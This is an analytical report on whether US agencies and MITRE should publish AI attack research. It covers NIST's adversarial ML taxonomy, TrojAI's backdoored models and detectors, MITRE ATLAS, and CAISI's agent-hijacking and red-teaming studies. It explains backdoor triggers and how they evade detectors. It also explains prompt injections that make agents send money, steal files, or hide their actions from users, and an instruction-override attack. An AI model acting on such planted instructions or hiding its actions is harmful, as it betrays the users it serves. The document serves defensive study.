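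Six people wrote the 2025 edition, including Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and two Cisco employees. Only two of the six worked at NIST, one of them at its AI testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Restricting the report would have been possible but awkward, because it had outside authors and drew on open research and public comments.

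The comments improved the report, and Vassilev and colleagues thank the people who suggested references. In 2025, Vassilev asked an audience to tell NIST about the latest attacks and defenses. But the report states that all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. Comments are therefore a poor way to report an unpatched weakness in a product, because NIST might have to disclose it. They are better suited to information that is already public or that the sender is willing to make public.

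On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, with comments due by December 18. The authors are the same except that Hyrum Anderson of Cisco is no longer listed with Vassilev and colleagues. The number has changed from AI 100-2 to Special Publication 2400-102, and the draft refers to "SI systems", where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term for AI.

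The main addition concerns AI agents. NIST (2026) says in its bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and defenses against them, and that it has a new index for such attacks. The March 2025 version had only a two-paragraph section on agents, and Vassilev and colleagues wrote that research on agent security was "still in its early stages". They did warn that a hijacked agent could run an attacker's code or steal data from the system it was working in. NIST's own testers have since devised attacks of this kind.

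The stated purpose is unchanged, including the phrase about a common language, and the bulletin does not mention the risk that attackers might use the report. The new subject, agents, could increase that risk. An attack on an agent usually consists of text, like a jailbreak, and a successful one can make the agent send money or delete files. A short description may therefore help an attacker more than four pages on poisoning an image classifier. But many of the businesses that now use agents have no security researchers and depend on guidance like this.

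Vassilev's 2025 presentation described the taxonomy as "maintained annually", but the second finished edition came 14 months after the first, and the latest draft came 20 months after that. This is quick for a government standard but slow compared with the development of AI agents. By late 2026, anyone who relied on the 2025 edition alone would have had little help with agents.

### The June 2026 proof and the case for regular updates

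On June 9, 2026, NIST (2026) also announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and bears on how often defenders need new information. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. If one of these statements is added as an axiom, the larger set still has unprovable truths of its own. In the announcement's title, NIST presents the new proof as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security.

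The parallel in security would be that any fixed set of safeguards leaves some attack uncovered, and that adding a safeguard against that attack would still leave another uncovered. If so, developers have to keep watching for new attacks and responding to them, which requires current information about what attackers are doing. A taxonomy that NIST revises regularly would provide some of that information.

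The 2026 proof strengthened a position that Vassilev and his co-authors on the NIST taxonomy had already taken. In 2025, Vassilev told an audience that other researchers' impossibility results made security "intractable". He and his co-authors had also said that most defenses are adopted because they seem to work, not because anyone has proved that they do.

One can accept the proof and still doubt the case for publishing. An argument like Gödel's typically shows that a gap exists, not that anyone can find it easily, and a system whose only remaining weaknesses take a decade to discover would be secure enough for most purposes. The stronger evidence for publishing is that researchers have repeatedly broken defenses soon after their release. The proof also supports the case against publishing, because if no set of safeguards is ever complete, attackers will always have something left to use.

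Antivirus companies can send their customers new detection rules every day without publicly explaining how to write the viruses, because they know who their customers are and can update their software directly. NIST has no list of the people who build or use AI systems, and it can't install defenses for them. A private service could reach large developers and federal agencies, but a small company that uses an AI agent to manage its email would probably hear about a new kind of attack only if someone published it.

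## TrojAI: published backdoored models and withheld test sets

The government has published backdoored models as well as the descriptions of backdoors in NIST's taxonomy. Under the TrojAI program, it trained thousands of models, planted backdoors in about half of them, and put many of the models online with software for making more. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, sponsored the program, according to the program's official page, *TrojAI*, though NIST's 2025 taxonomy attributes it to DARPA. NIST was one of four testing partners.

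IARPA called for TrojAI proposals in May 2019, about three months after DARPA's call for GARD, and work began in 2020. IARPA later extended the program to cover removing backdoors as well as finding them. The research teams finished in late 2024. The program's manager, Kristopher Reese, and its researchers and testers reported the results in January 2026 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

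TrojAI dealt with models that someone else had trained. IARPA's example is a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. A buyer usually can't check the training data, so TrojAI's detectors had to find the backdoor by inspecting the finished model. Kiran Karra, a research engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped run the tests, said the AI supply chain "will probably always have holes", partly because the best models cost so much to train that people often buy them.

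### How NIST ran the tests

For the early rounds, the testers made pictures by placing a traffic sign on a background such as a street scene. They planted backdoors much as in BadNets, by adding a trigger such as a red polygon to some pictures of one sign and relabeling them. They often put the trigger on other signs too but kept the correct labels, so the model learned to react to the trigger only on the chosen sign.

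Later triggers worked only in a certain position or color, or were photo filters applied to the whole image. In one set of language models, a trigger phrase made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

A badly trained clean model makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor, so the testers tried to make every model accurate and reasonably resistant to evasion attacks.

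NIST usually divided a round's models into three sets. It published the training set so that teams could build detectors from known examples, and withheld the test set and a "holdout" set. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial trial. Those rounds used 19,264 models, with 8,770 in the training sets and 10,494 in the withheld sets.

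Teams sent NIST their detectors as software containers. NIST ran them on its own machines, without network access. Each detector had to estimate the probability that each test model contained a backdoor, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Researchers outside the program could also enter if they named a contact at their institution. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

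NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which it averaged over all the test models:

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the model is backdoored. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it 99.9% scores 6.9. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence.

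The program later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The choice of measure could determine whether a detector appeared better than chance. One detector in the second round had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than always answering with a probability of 0.5, but its ROC-AUC was 0.71.

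### How well detectors worked on different models

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably produces the same wrong answer, and treats that change as a possible trigger. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the program's most successful approach.

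The table gives the best trigger inversion scores they report for 17 rounds. It does not include weight analysis, which may have done better in some rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as judging a review's tone | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Agents that navigate a simple grid | 2 | 1.00 |
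| Android malware detectors | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of botnet traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on large language models is less impressive than it looks, because that round's test set had only 12 models and the testers had trained the backdoors in so heavily that they were easy to find. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" always supplied the other two words. A detector could exploit this by trying different first words and looking for continuations with suspiciously high probability.

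The testers later ran that round's four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger if many people use the model or the trigger can appear many times.

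When NIST tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many that had done well in their own round did badly, although one team's later entries did better across rounds. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores do not indicate the general quality of a detection method.

Clean models can also develop similar weaknesses by themselves, and these caused false alarms throughout the program. A model that has seen cows mainly in fields may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Such weaknesses are still worth finding, but a buyer who finds one can't conclude that anybody sabotaged the model.

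Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is feasible but not simple, and describe large language models as a security crisis. There are too many possible text inputs to search, and newer triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation instead of fixed phrases. TrojAI's largest models had about 9 billion parameters, and the program did not test AI agents built on language models.

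### Removing a backdoor

The program scored removal by a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the shares of attempts in which the trigger works before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after treatment. If treatment cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.95, so fidelity is about 0.86.

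On image classifiers, the best method described in the final report scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures), while pruning the model's parameters scored 0.52. The best method corrects the model's internal signals as it processes each picture. But its developers trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 clean pictures for reference. A company worried about one purchased model would rarely have that much material.

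Large language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard in late December 2024 scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time in the models it had treated. Even that score overstates how well the entry worked, because clean models get full marks on the measure's first factor, so a method that changed nothing would score above zero.

As the program was ending, Reese told SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that training a smaller model to imitate a larger one was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. The final report, however, calls complete removal an unsolved problem and says a defender can't be certain that a treated model is clean. It therefore recommends several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs, and monitoring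 for odd behavior. Reese and colleagues write that other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue the work.

### Why IARPA paid for public code that plants backdoors

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes the public software, which researchers at Johns Hopkins wrote with IARPA funding. The user chooses a dataset, a trigger, the share of examples to poison and a type of model. The software alters the data, trains as many models as the user wants, and measures whether each one behaves normally without the trigger and misbehaves with it. To demonstrate it, Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 models meant to read a handwritten 4 as a 5 when a small pattern was present.

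Karra and colleagues wanted to make backdoor research easier to reproduce and compare, and to help people develop countermeasures and test detectors quickly. Researchers poisoned data and trained models in different ways, so they had trouble repeating one another's results, and nobody knew whether a detector that caught one kind of trigger would catch another. In the demonstration, a well-known detector called Neural Cleanse flagged only about 18% of the models it checked, which showed why this work was needed.

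In the final report, Reese and colleagues call publishing the datasets and the leaderboard a strategic decision to "engage the broad research community from its start". They say IARPA generally tackles the intelligence agencies' hard problems by drawing on talent around the world, and they think this is especially necessary in AI security because attackers keep innovating. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) also invited outside researchers to test their detection methods on the program's data.

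Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more outside participation. But Reese told SIGNAL Media that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. The program's own teams produced more than 150 publications.

IARPA probably also had a more practical interest in releasing the code. Intelligence agencies that buy commercial models are safer if the sellers can check them first. Reese hoped that TrojAI would lead to commercial "anti-virus" products for AI and to an independent body that tests models before the government buys them. Companies could hardly develop either from secret research. IARPA did not give this reason itself; it is inferred from Reese's hopes.

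The code also saves an attacker work, which is the obvious objection to publishing it. The experiments offer some guidance on avoiding detection. Neural Cleanse caught about 20% of the models whose trigger stayed in one place, but only 14% of those whose trigger moved. Karra and colleagues also planned to add backdoor methods that other researchers had designed to evade detectors. A defender needs such examples to test a detector properly, but an attacker could use them to choose a backdoor. Karra and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

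However, their code gave attackers little new. Researchers had published the BadNets method in 2017, and Reese said in 2024 that people can plant backdoors "with relative ease", while finding them is harder. An attacker may need only one backdoored model, whereas someone developing a detector may need hundreds, with different triggers and settings. Software that makes them in bulk therefore saves the defender more work. The attacker still has to get a victim to use the model, which the code doesn't help with.

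The published models themselves would also be of little use to an attacker. They do tasks such as classifying artificial street scenes, and nobody is likely to put one into a military system.

According to the final report, hidden triggers have not yet appeared in real attacks. Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This suggests that six years of public code did little harm, but the evidence is weak because the detectors can miss a carefully planted backdoor.

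The case for openness is weakest for research on evading detection. Reese and colleagues reported that less reliable triggers can defeat the best detectors for language models. That result helps defenders decide what to work on next, but it also gives attackers a method to try.

### Why NIST withheld the test sets

NIST kept the test models secret so that researchers could not examine each one by hand and work out the answers themselves. IARPA wanted software that could inspect a model without an expert's help, so scores based on manual work would have been misleading. Secrecy also meant that detectors were tested on triggers their developers had not seen, as they would be in a real attack.

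A team learns a little about a secret test set each time it sees a score. Suppose a team submits 50 detectors that only guess, and NIST measures their accuracy on 100 models. Most will be right about 50% of the time, but the best will typically reach about 61% by luck. The team might mistake this for progress, but the same detector would probably score about 50% on a new set of models.

NIST used the holdout set to check whether teams had learned to game the test. In the fourth round, it found that detectors often did better on the published training models than on the withheld ones, so some teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the published models. But the detectors it examined did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not gamed the test.

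NIST's release of withheld data after a round ended supports the view that it had not withheld the data for national security reasons. When the first round closed in August 2020, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced that the test and holdout data would soon be public. The government's data catalogue includes the second round's holdout set, listed as NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. NIST also released models it had not used in the rounds, with a warning that they might be badly trained. Models too dangerous to publish during a round would have been just as dangerous afterward.

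The program later kept old rounds open to new entries. This gave NIST a reason to withhold those rounds' test sets for longer, again to keep the test fair.

Anyone could learn how the TrojAI testers made the models and study thousands of examples, but only the testers knew which of the withheld models had backdoors. This is a little like Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, since the method was public and the secret was small enough to replace for the next round. The secrecy kept participants from learning the answers in advance, but attackers could still learn the general technique.

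Withholding the test sets also had drawbacks. Research software often breaks without its author present, and teams had to debug theirs through slow exchanges with NIST's server. Replacing the test sets became harder as models grew, because someone had to train every new test model. A 2021 round on judging the tone of text had 504 test models, while the three rounds on large language models had 12, 21 and 136.

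## MITRE ATLAS: a public catalogue of attacks with restricted incident reports

MITRE publishes attackers' methods in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a free online catalogue, but withholds the names of organizations that report attacks on their AI systems. NIST also held back TrojAI's test models to keep a competition fair. MITRE arranges ATLAS by the steps of an attack, from the first research on a target to the final damage, while NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by kind.

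### ATT&CK, the catalogue MITRE copied

MITRE took this arrangement from ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATT&CK began in 2013 in a research project on detecting intruders who are already inside a network. One team at MITRE played the attackers and another the defenders, but they had no common way to describe what the attackers did. Adam Pennington, who leads ATT&CK, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that a colleague's team solved this with a spreadsheet of behavior seen in real attackers. MITRE published ATT&CK in 2015, hoping others would find it useful and contribute in return.

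A tactic in ATT&CK is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining account credentials. A technique is a way to reach that goal, such as copying credentials from a computer's memory. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of ATT&CK's content comes from public reports of attacks. MITRE also adds some new techniques from published research because they "often get used in the wild quickly".

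ATT&CK began as a spreadsheet and is now much larger. As of October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques used against business networks and 182 groups of attackers across the whole catalogue.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft and MITRE released the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Eleven other organizations contributed, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and Two Six Labs, the developer of GARD's testbed. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that 25 of the 28 businesses the company surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts tended to see attacks on these systems as a future problem.

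Microsoft said the matrix copied ATT&CK's format because analysts already knew it. The two organizations filled the matrix with attacks they had confirmed would work against systems in commercial use. Mikel Rodriguez, then director of machine learning research at MITRE, defended this choice in an interview MITRE published, saying that people who try to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere".

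MITRE renamed the matrix ATLAS in 2021. Its executives presented the work as a matter of national security but did not treat that as a reason for secrecy. Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE Labs, warned that adversaries could steal or reverse-engineer American AI systems and copy them at a fraction of the cost. Doug Robbins, a vice president there, said national security required cooperation from private companies as well as public investment (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*).

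### Growth and the new material on AI agents

The table combines figures from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025), CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* and a later, undated count in EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, calls all 178 entries techniques, but that count evidently includes sub-techniques.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
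|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 170 | 57 |
| Later count | 16 | 178 | 68 |

Many recent additions to ATLAS are attacks on AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for attacking agents, after working with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. In one, the attacker plants text in an agent's memory to affect later conversations. In another, the attacker gets an agent to send out private data through its own tools, such as email.

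The same release gave each technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a laboratory, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS therefore includes some techniques that no attacker is known to have used in a real incident.

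*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one project with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases, far more often than NIST revises its taxonomy. When people in the AI security community reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act across a person's accounts and devices without constant supervision, MITRE quickly investigated and published the likely attack chains and ways to block them.

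### Who paid for ATLAS and who approved its release

MITRE, which publishes ATLAS, is a private nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers but also works with companies. ATLAS is therefore not a government publication in the way that NIST's taxonomy is. No known public document names an agency that commissioned ATLAS or paid for its creation.

MITRE names its sponsor for some other projects, such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register of known software flaws that it runs for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gives no similar credit for ATLAS, which suggests that ATLAS has no single federal sponsor, although some of the money may have come indirectly from federal contracts.

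Companies have helped pay for the recent growth. The Secure AI project, which Cunningham and Dotter describe, belongs to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which MITRE (2024) calls privately funded. The center asked more companies to contribute expertise and funding in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024). Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Seven of the 16 are headquartered abroad, among them Siemens and Fujitsu, so MITRE could hardly have limited the results to the US government.

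The September 2025 release is marked "Approved for public release. Distribution unlimited" and has a reference number, but it doesn't name an agency. MITRE puts similar numbers on its other publications, so its own staff probably approved the release. They may also have consulted a federal sponsor.

The government still has close ties to the work. MITRE's ATLAS team started a NATO group on threats to AI in 2023, and Christina Liaghati, who led ATLAS, also set up a MITRE laboratory that looks for risks in government AI systems. A CISA official sits on the 12-member council that MITRE formed in February 2026 to advise it on ATT&CK, but MITRE (2026) says the council has no governing authority. Publishing ATLAS is therefore best treated as MITRE's own decision, made with companies, and there is no sign that the government objected. It is weaker evidence of official policy than DARPA's decision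 about GARD.

### A case study: the ShadowRay attacks

Each case study in ATLAS breaks one attack down into techniques. ShadowRay is the name of a series of attacks on users of Ray, open-source software for running AI programs across many computers. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, summarize what happened. In general terms, it fits ATLAS's tactics as follows:

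1. **Reconnaissance.** The attackers had to find groups of computers running Ray that they could reach over the internet.
2. **Initial access.** Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission, so the attackers could use it.
3. **Execution.** They ran programs of their choice on the victims' computers.
4. **Collection and exfiltration.** They found sensitive information and stole it.
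5. **Impact.** They used the computers to mine cryptocurrency while the victims paid the bills.

The attacks went on for seven months and cost users an estimated total of almost $1 billion in hijacked machines and computing time. People disagreed about whether the missing check was a flaw or an intended feature, so security scans did not test for it. Attackers had already been using the weakness for months when MITRE published the case, so the case study was more useful to other Ray users, whose scanners might not have warned them, than to attackers.

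Unlike the ShadowRay attack, some attacks require fooling a model. For these, ATLAS has two tactics that ATT&CK lacks. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gains access to the model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as designing a misleading input.

Another case study describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team worked on a copy of the model, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Microsoft said that year that stealing a model is often a step toward evading it, a link an analyst could miss by studying each technique separately.

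### The incident-sharing scheme

Case studies depend on someone being willing to describe an attack. In October 2024 MITRE announced a separate scheme, AI Incident Sharing, for organizations that would not do so publicly. It works as follows:

- **Who may report.** Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. The form has few required fields, to encourage people to use it.
- **Who may read the reports.** MITRE considers organizations that submit an incident for membership in a trusted group, and only members receive the data.
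- **What MITRE collects.** Useful details include the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the attack.
- **What MITRE removes.** It anonymizes and sanitizes each report before sharing it. Its announcements do not set out exactly which details it deletes.

The public can read the techniques and case studies in ATLAS, but not the shared incident reports. MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports or members the scheme has, or how many reports have led to new ATLAS entries. Organizations that don't mind publicity can instead submit case studies to ATLAS, and MITRE has published some of these. One describes how attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's face recognition system, causing losses of more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023).

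### Why MITRE protects victims but not techniques

MITRE says it anonymizes reports to get more of them. Liaghati told IT Brew that organizations could share incidents without worrying about damage to their reputations (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). Clancy made a similar argument in 2020, saying analysts would share real attack data only through a neutral party they trusted to protect their privacy. MITRE had experience with this, since it also runs a scheme for sharing aviation safety data.

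A bank that learns how attackers tricked another bank's fraud detector can test its own detector without knowing which bank was attacked. The name matters mostly to the victim's customers, competitors and regulators, and to other attackers looking for a target that may still be vulnerable. MITRE's announcements focus on reputation, so the idea that anonymity also protects vulnerable targets is an inference. Anonymity also means that customers may never learn that a company failed to protect them, and that outside researchers can't check the reports or count the attacks.

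MITRE does publish some specific weaknesses. The CVE list names the product that has each flaw so that users know what to fix. But it covers flaws that someone has already disclosed, and it does not identify the organizations that attackers have used them against.

A private nonprofit may also be better placed than NIST to receive such reports, because the Freedom of Information Act, which covers comments sent to NIST, would not normally apply to a privately funded center at MITRE. MITRE has not given this as a reason for running the scheme itself.

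### Whether a catalogue of steps guides attackers

ATLAS arranges attacks by step, which could help an attacker more than a list of research papers would. A beginner who has gained access to a company's chatbot could look up what other attackers did next. ATLAS also collects methods from many papers and incidents and shows which have worked outside a laboratory. EC-Council recommends it to "offensive practitioners", meaning professional testers, who want to understand how attacks on AI can be executed, but criminals can read the same entries.

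The usual reply draws on more than a decade of experience with ATT&CK. Most of its techniques come from reports of real attacks, so at least some attackers already knew them. Publishing the methods mainly helps defenders, because they have to prepare for many routes into a system while an attacker needs only one.

Defenders use ATT&CK heavily. MITRE's *By the People, for the People* (2025) reports that people use it in more than 190 countries, and that over 80% of North American organizations in a 2022 survey called it critical or very important to their security operations. MITRE also estimates that ATT&CK saves companies and agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate deserves less weight because MITRE is promoting its own product and does not show how many attacks ATT&CK prevented.

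This is good evidence that the catalogue helps defenders, but attackers don't answer surveys, so it doesn't show how much the catalogue helps them. MITRE says that new techniques quickly come into use and treats this as a reason to warn defenders early, but the speed also suggests that attackers read published research.

The reply is weaker for ATLAS for two reasons. ATLAS includes techniques that have worked only in a laboratory, so it may bring some of them to attackers' attention. Defenders are also less prepared. ATT&CK lists 703 strategies for detecting attacks on business networks, and many companies already keep the records they need to use them. CyberDefenders, which trains security staff, says most teams have no comparable view of attacks on AI models. For example, they do not log the queries that could reveal someone copying a model.

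In 2023 MITRE also released plugins that carry out some ATLAS techniques through Caldera, its software for imitating attackers. Cunningham and Dotter describe further code that tests company chatbots with prompt injection and lets the user choose the model. They say MITRE plans to release it publicly. Working code saves an attacker more effort than an ATLAS entry does, so ATT&CK's record as a catalogue supports publishing the entries more strongly than publishing the code.

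## Federal tests that devised new attacks on AI agents

MITRE's ATLAS mostly records attacks that other people have used or demonstrated, and DARPA required researchers in its GARD program to rely on published attacks. NIST's AI testing center has gone further by inventing attacks on commercial AI agents. It usually publishes how often these attacks work and what they could achieve, but keeps their text private.

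The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's list of the center's publications. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evidently because a September 2026 order told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

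### The 2025 study of agent hijacking

Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection in which text planted in an email, file or web page makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, published a study of it on January 17, 2025, which is now online as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

The testers used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the file containing the bill also contains a planted instruction to send money to someone else. The software then checks whether the money moved in the simulated bank. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that this is safer than having a language model judge the result,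 because the same planted text could fool the judge.

The institute tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The testers first added attacker tasks with more serious consequences. They tried to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. They often succeeded at all three.

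They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of user tasks from the simulated workspace and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the system an agent works in.

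Both figures describe the same model, so anyone who saw only the first would have thought it much safer than it was. But the 81% comes from a simulation and doesn't show how often criminals would succeed against a real product.

An average can also be misleading. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks often succeeded in running a malicious program. They rarely achieved large-scale data theft, but the institute warned against ignoring it because the damage would be so great.

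Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker who fails may simply try again. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works only 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, it would have risen to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing in some scenarios despite the repetition.

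### What the institute released and withheld

The institute published its improved version of AgentDojo to support research on agent security. It argued that public test frameworks stay useful only if researchers keep improving them. U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the catalogue record for the code, lists four changes:

- a connection to Inspect, the UK institute's testing software
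- corrections to faulty tasks, and the removal of some poor ones
- new attacker tasks that involve stealing data in bulk
- a simulated computer terminal, with tasks that test whether an attacker can run programs on it.

The institute published the testbed, the attackers' goals and the success rates, but not the text of the new attacks that produced the 81% rate. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the British government, confirms that the better attacks from the joint exercise "are not publicly available".

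The institute did not explain in the study why it withheld the text of its attacks. It most likely did so because anyone could have pasted the text into an email to a person whose assistant ran on the same model. It may also have wanted to keep the attacks for later tests, because a developer could train a model to resist a published attack without making it much safer against others. TrojAI's testers withheld their test models for a similar reason.

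Withholding the attacks makes it harder for defenders to test their agents. The version on Inspect Evals includes only one attack, a message that claims to override the agent's earlier instructions. In a June 2025 test, this attack hijacked a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.5% of the time. A company that took this as the model's real level of risk would be making the mistake the institute had warned about. The company can add its own attacks, but it needs someone who is good at writing them.

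Attackers could practice on the released software, as they could on GARD's testbed, but ETH Zurich had already published AgentDojo, which the institute built on. Most of what the institute added was a set of harmful goals, such as stealing files, that criminals could think of themselves.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws with help from ChatGPT Agent itself.

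CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into.

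CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI published its account on September 12, which gave the success rate and the general method but not the details needed to repeat the attack. On September 25, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the companies' own posts for the specific improvements.

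This was coordinated disclosure, which was possible because part of the attack depended on software flaws that OpenAI could fix. The public learned that hijacking can make an otherwise harmless flaw dangerous, which also applies to other companies' agents.

CAISI also reported weaknesses privately to Anthropic. CAISI and the UK institute each tested several versions of the company's defense against jailbreaks before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen the defense. To explain its relationship with the developers, NIST cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to help protect American companies from AI security risks. That is a reason to tell developers about flaws, but NIST did not say why it left them to give the technical account.

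### The red-teaming competition

A red team plays the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan opened this work to the public with a $40,000 competition to hijack AI agents. Three CAISI staff members co-wrote the paper on the results, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

The competition had 41 scenarios in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and gave no sign of it in its final reply. An agent might mark an urgent email as read and then give the user an ordinary summary of the inbox. Users seldom read an agent's full record of actions, so they could miss such an attack.

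The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. All 13 models failed at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are much lower than the 81% in the 2025 study, but they include every failed draft, so they measure how hard it was to find a working attack, not how reliable it was once found. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The test conditions also differed from real ones. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made attacks easier, and the organizers asked companies to turn off the extra filters that some of them normally use.

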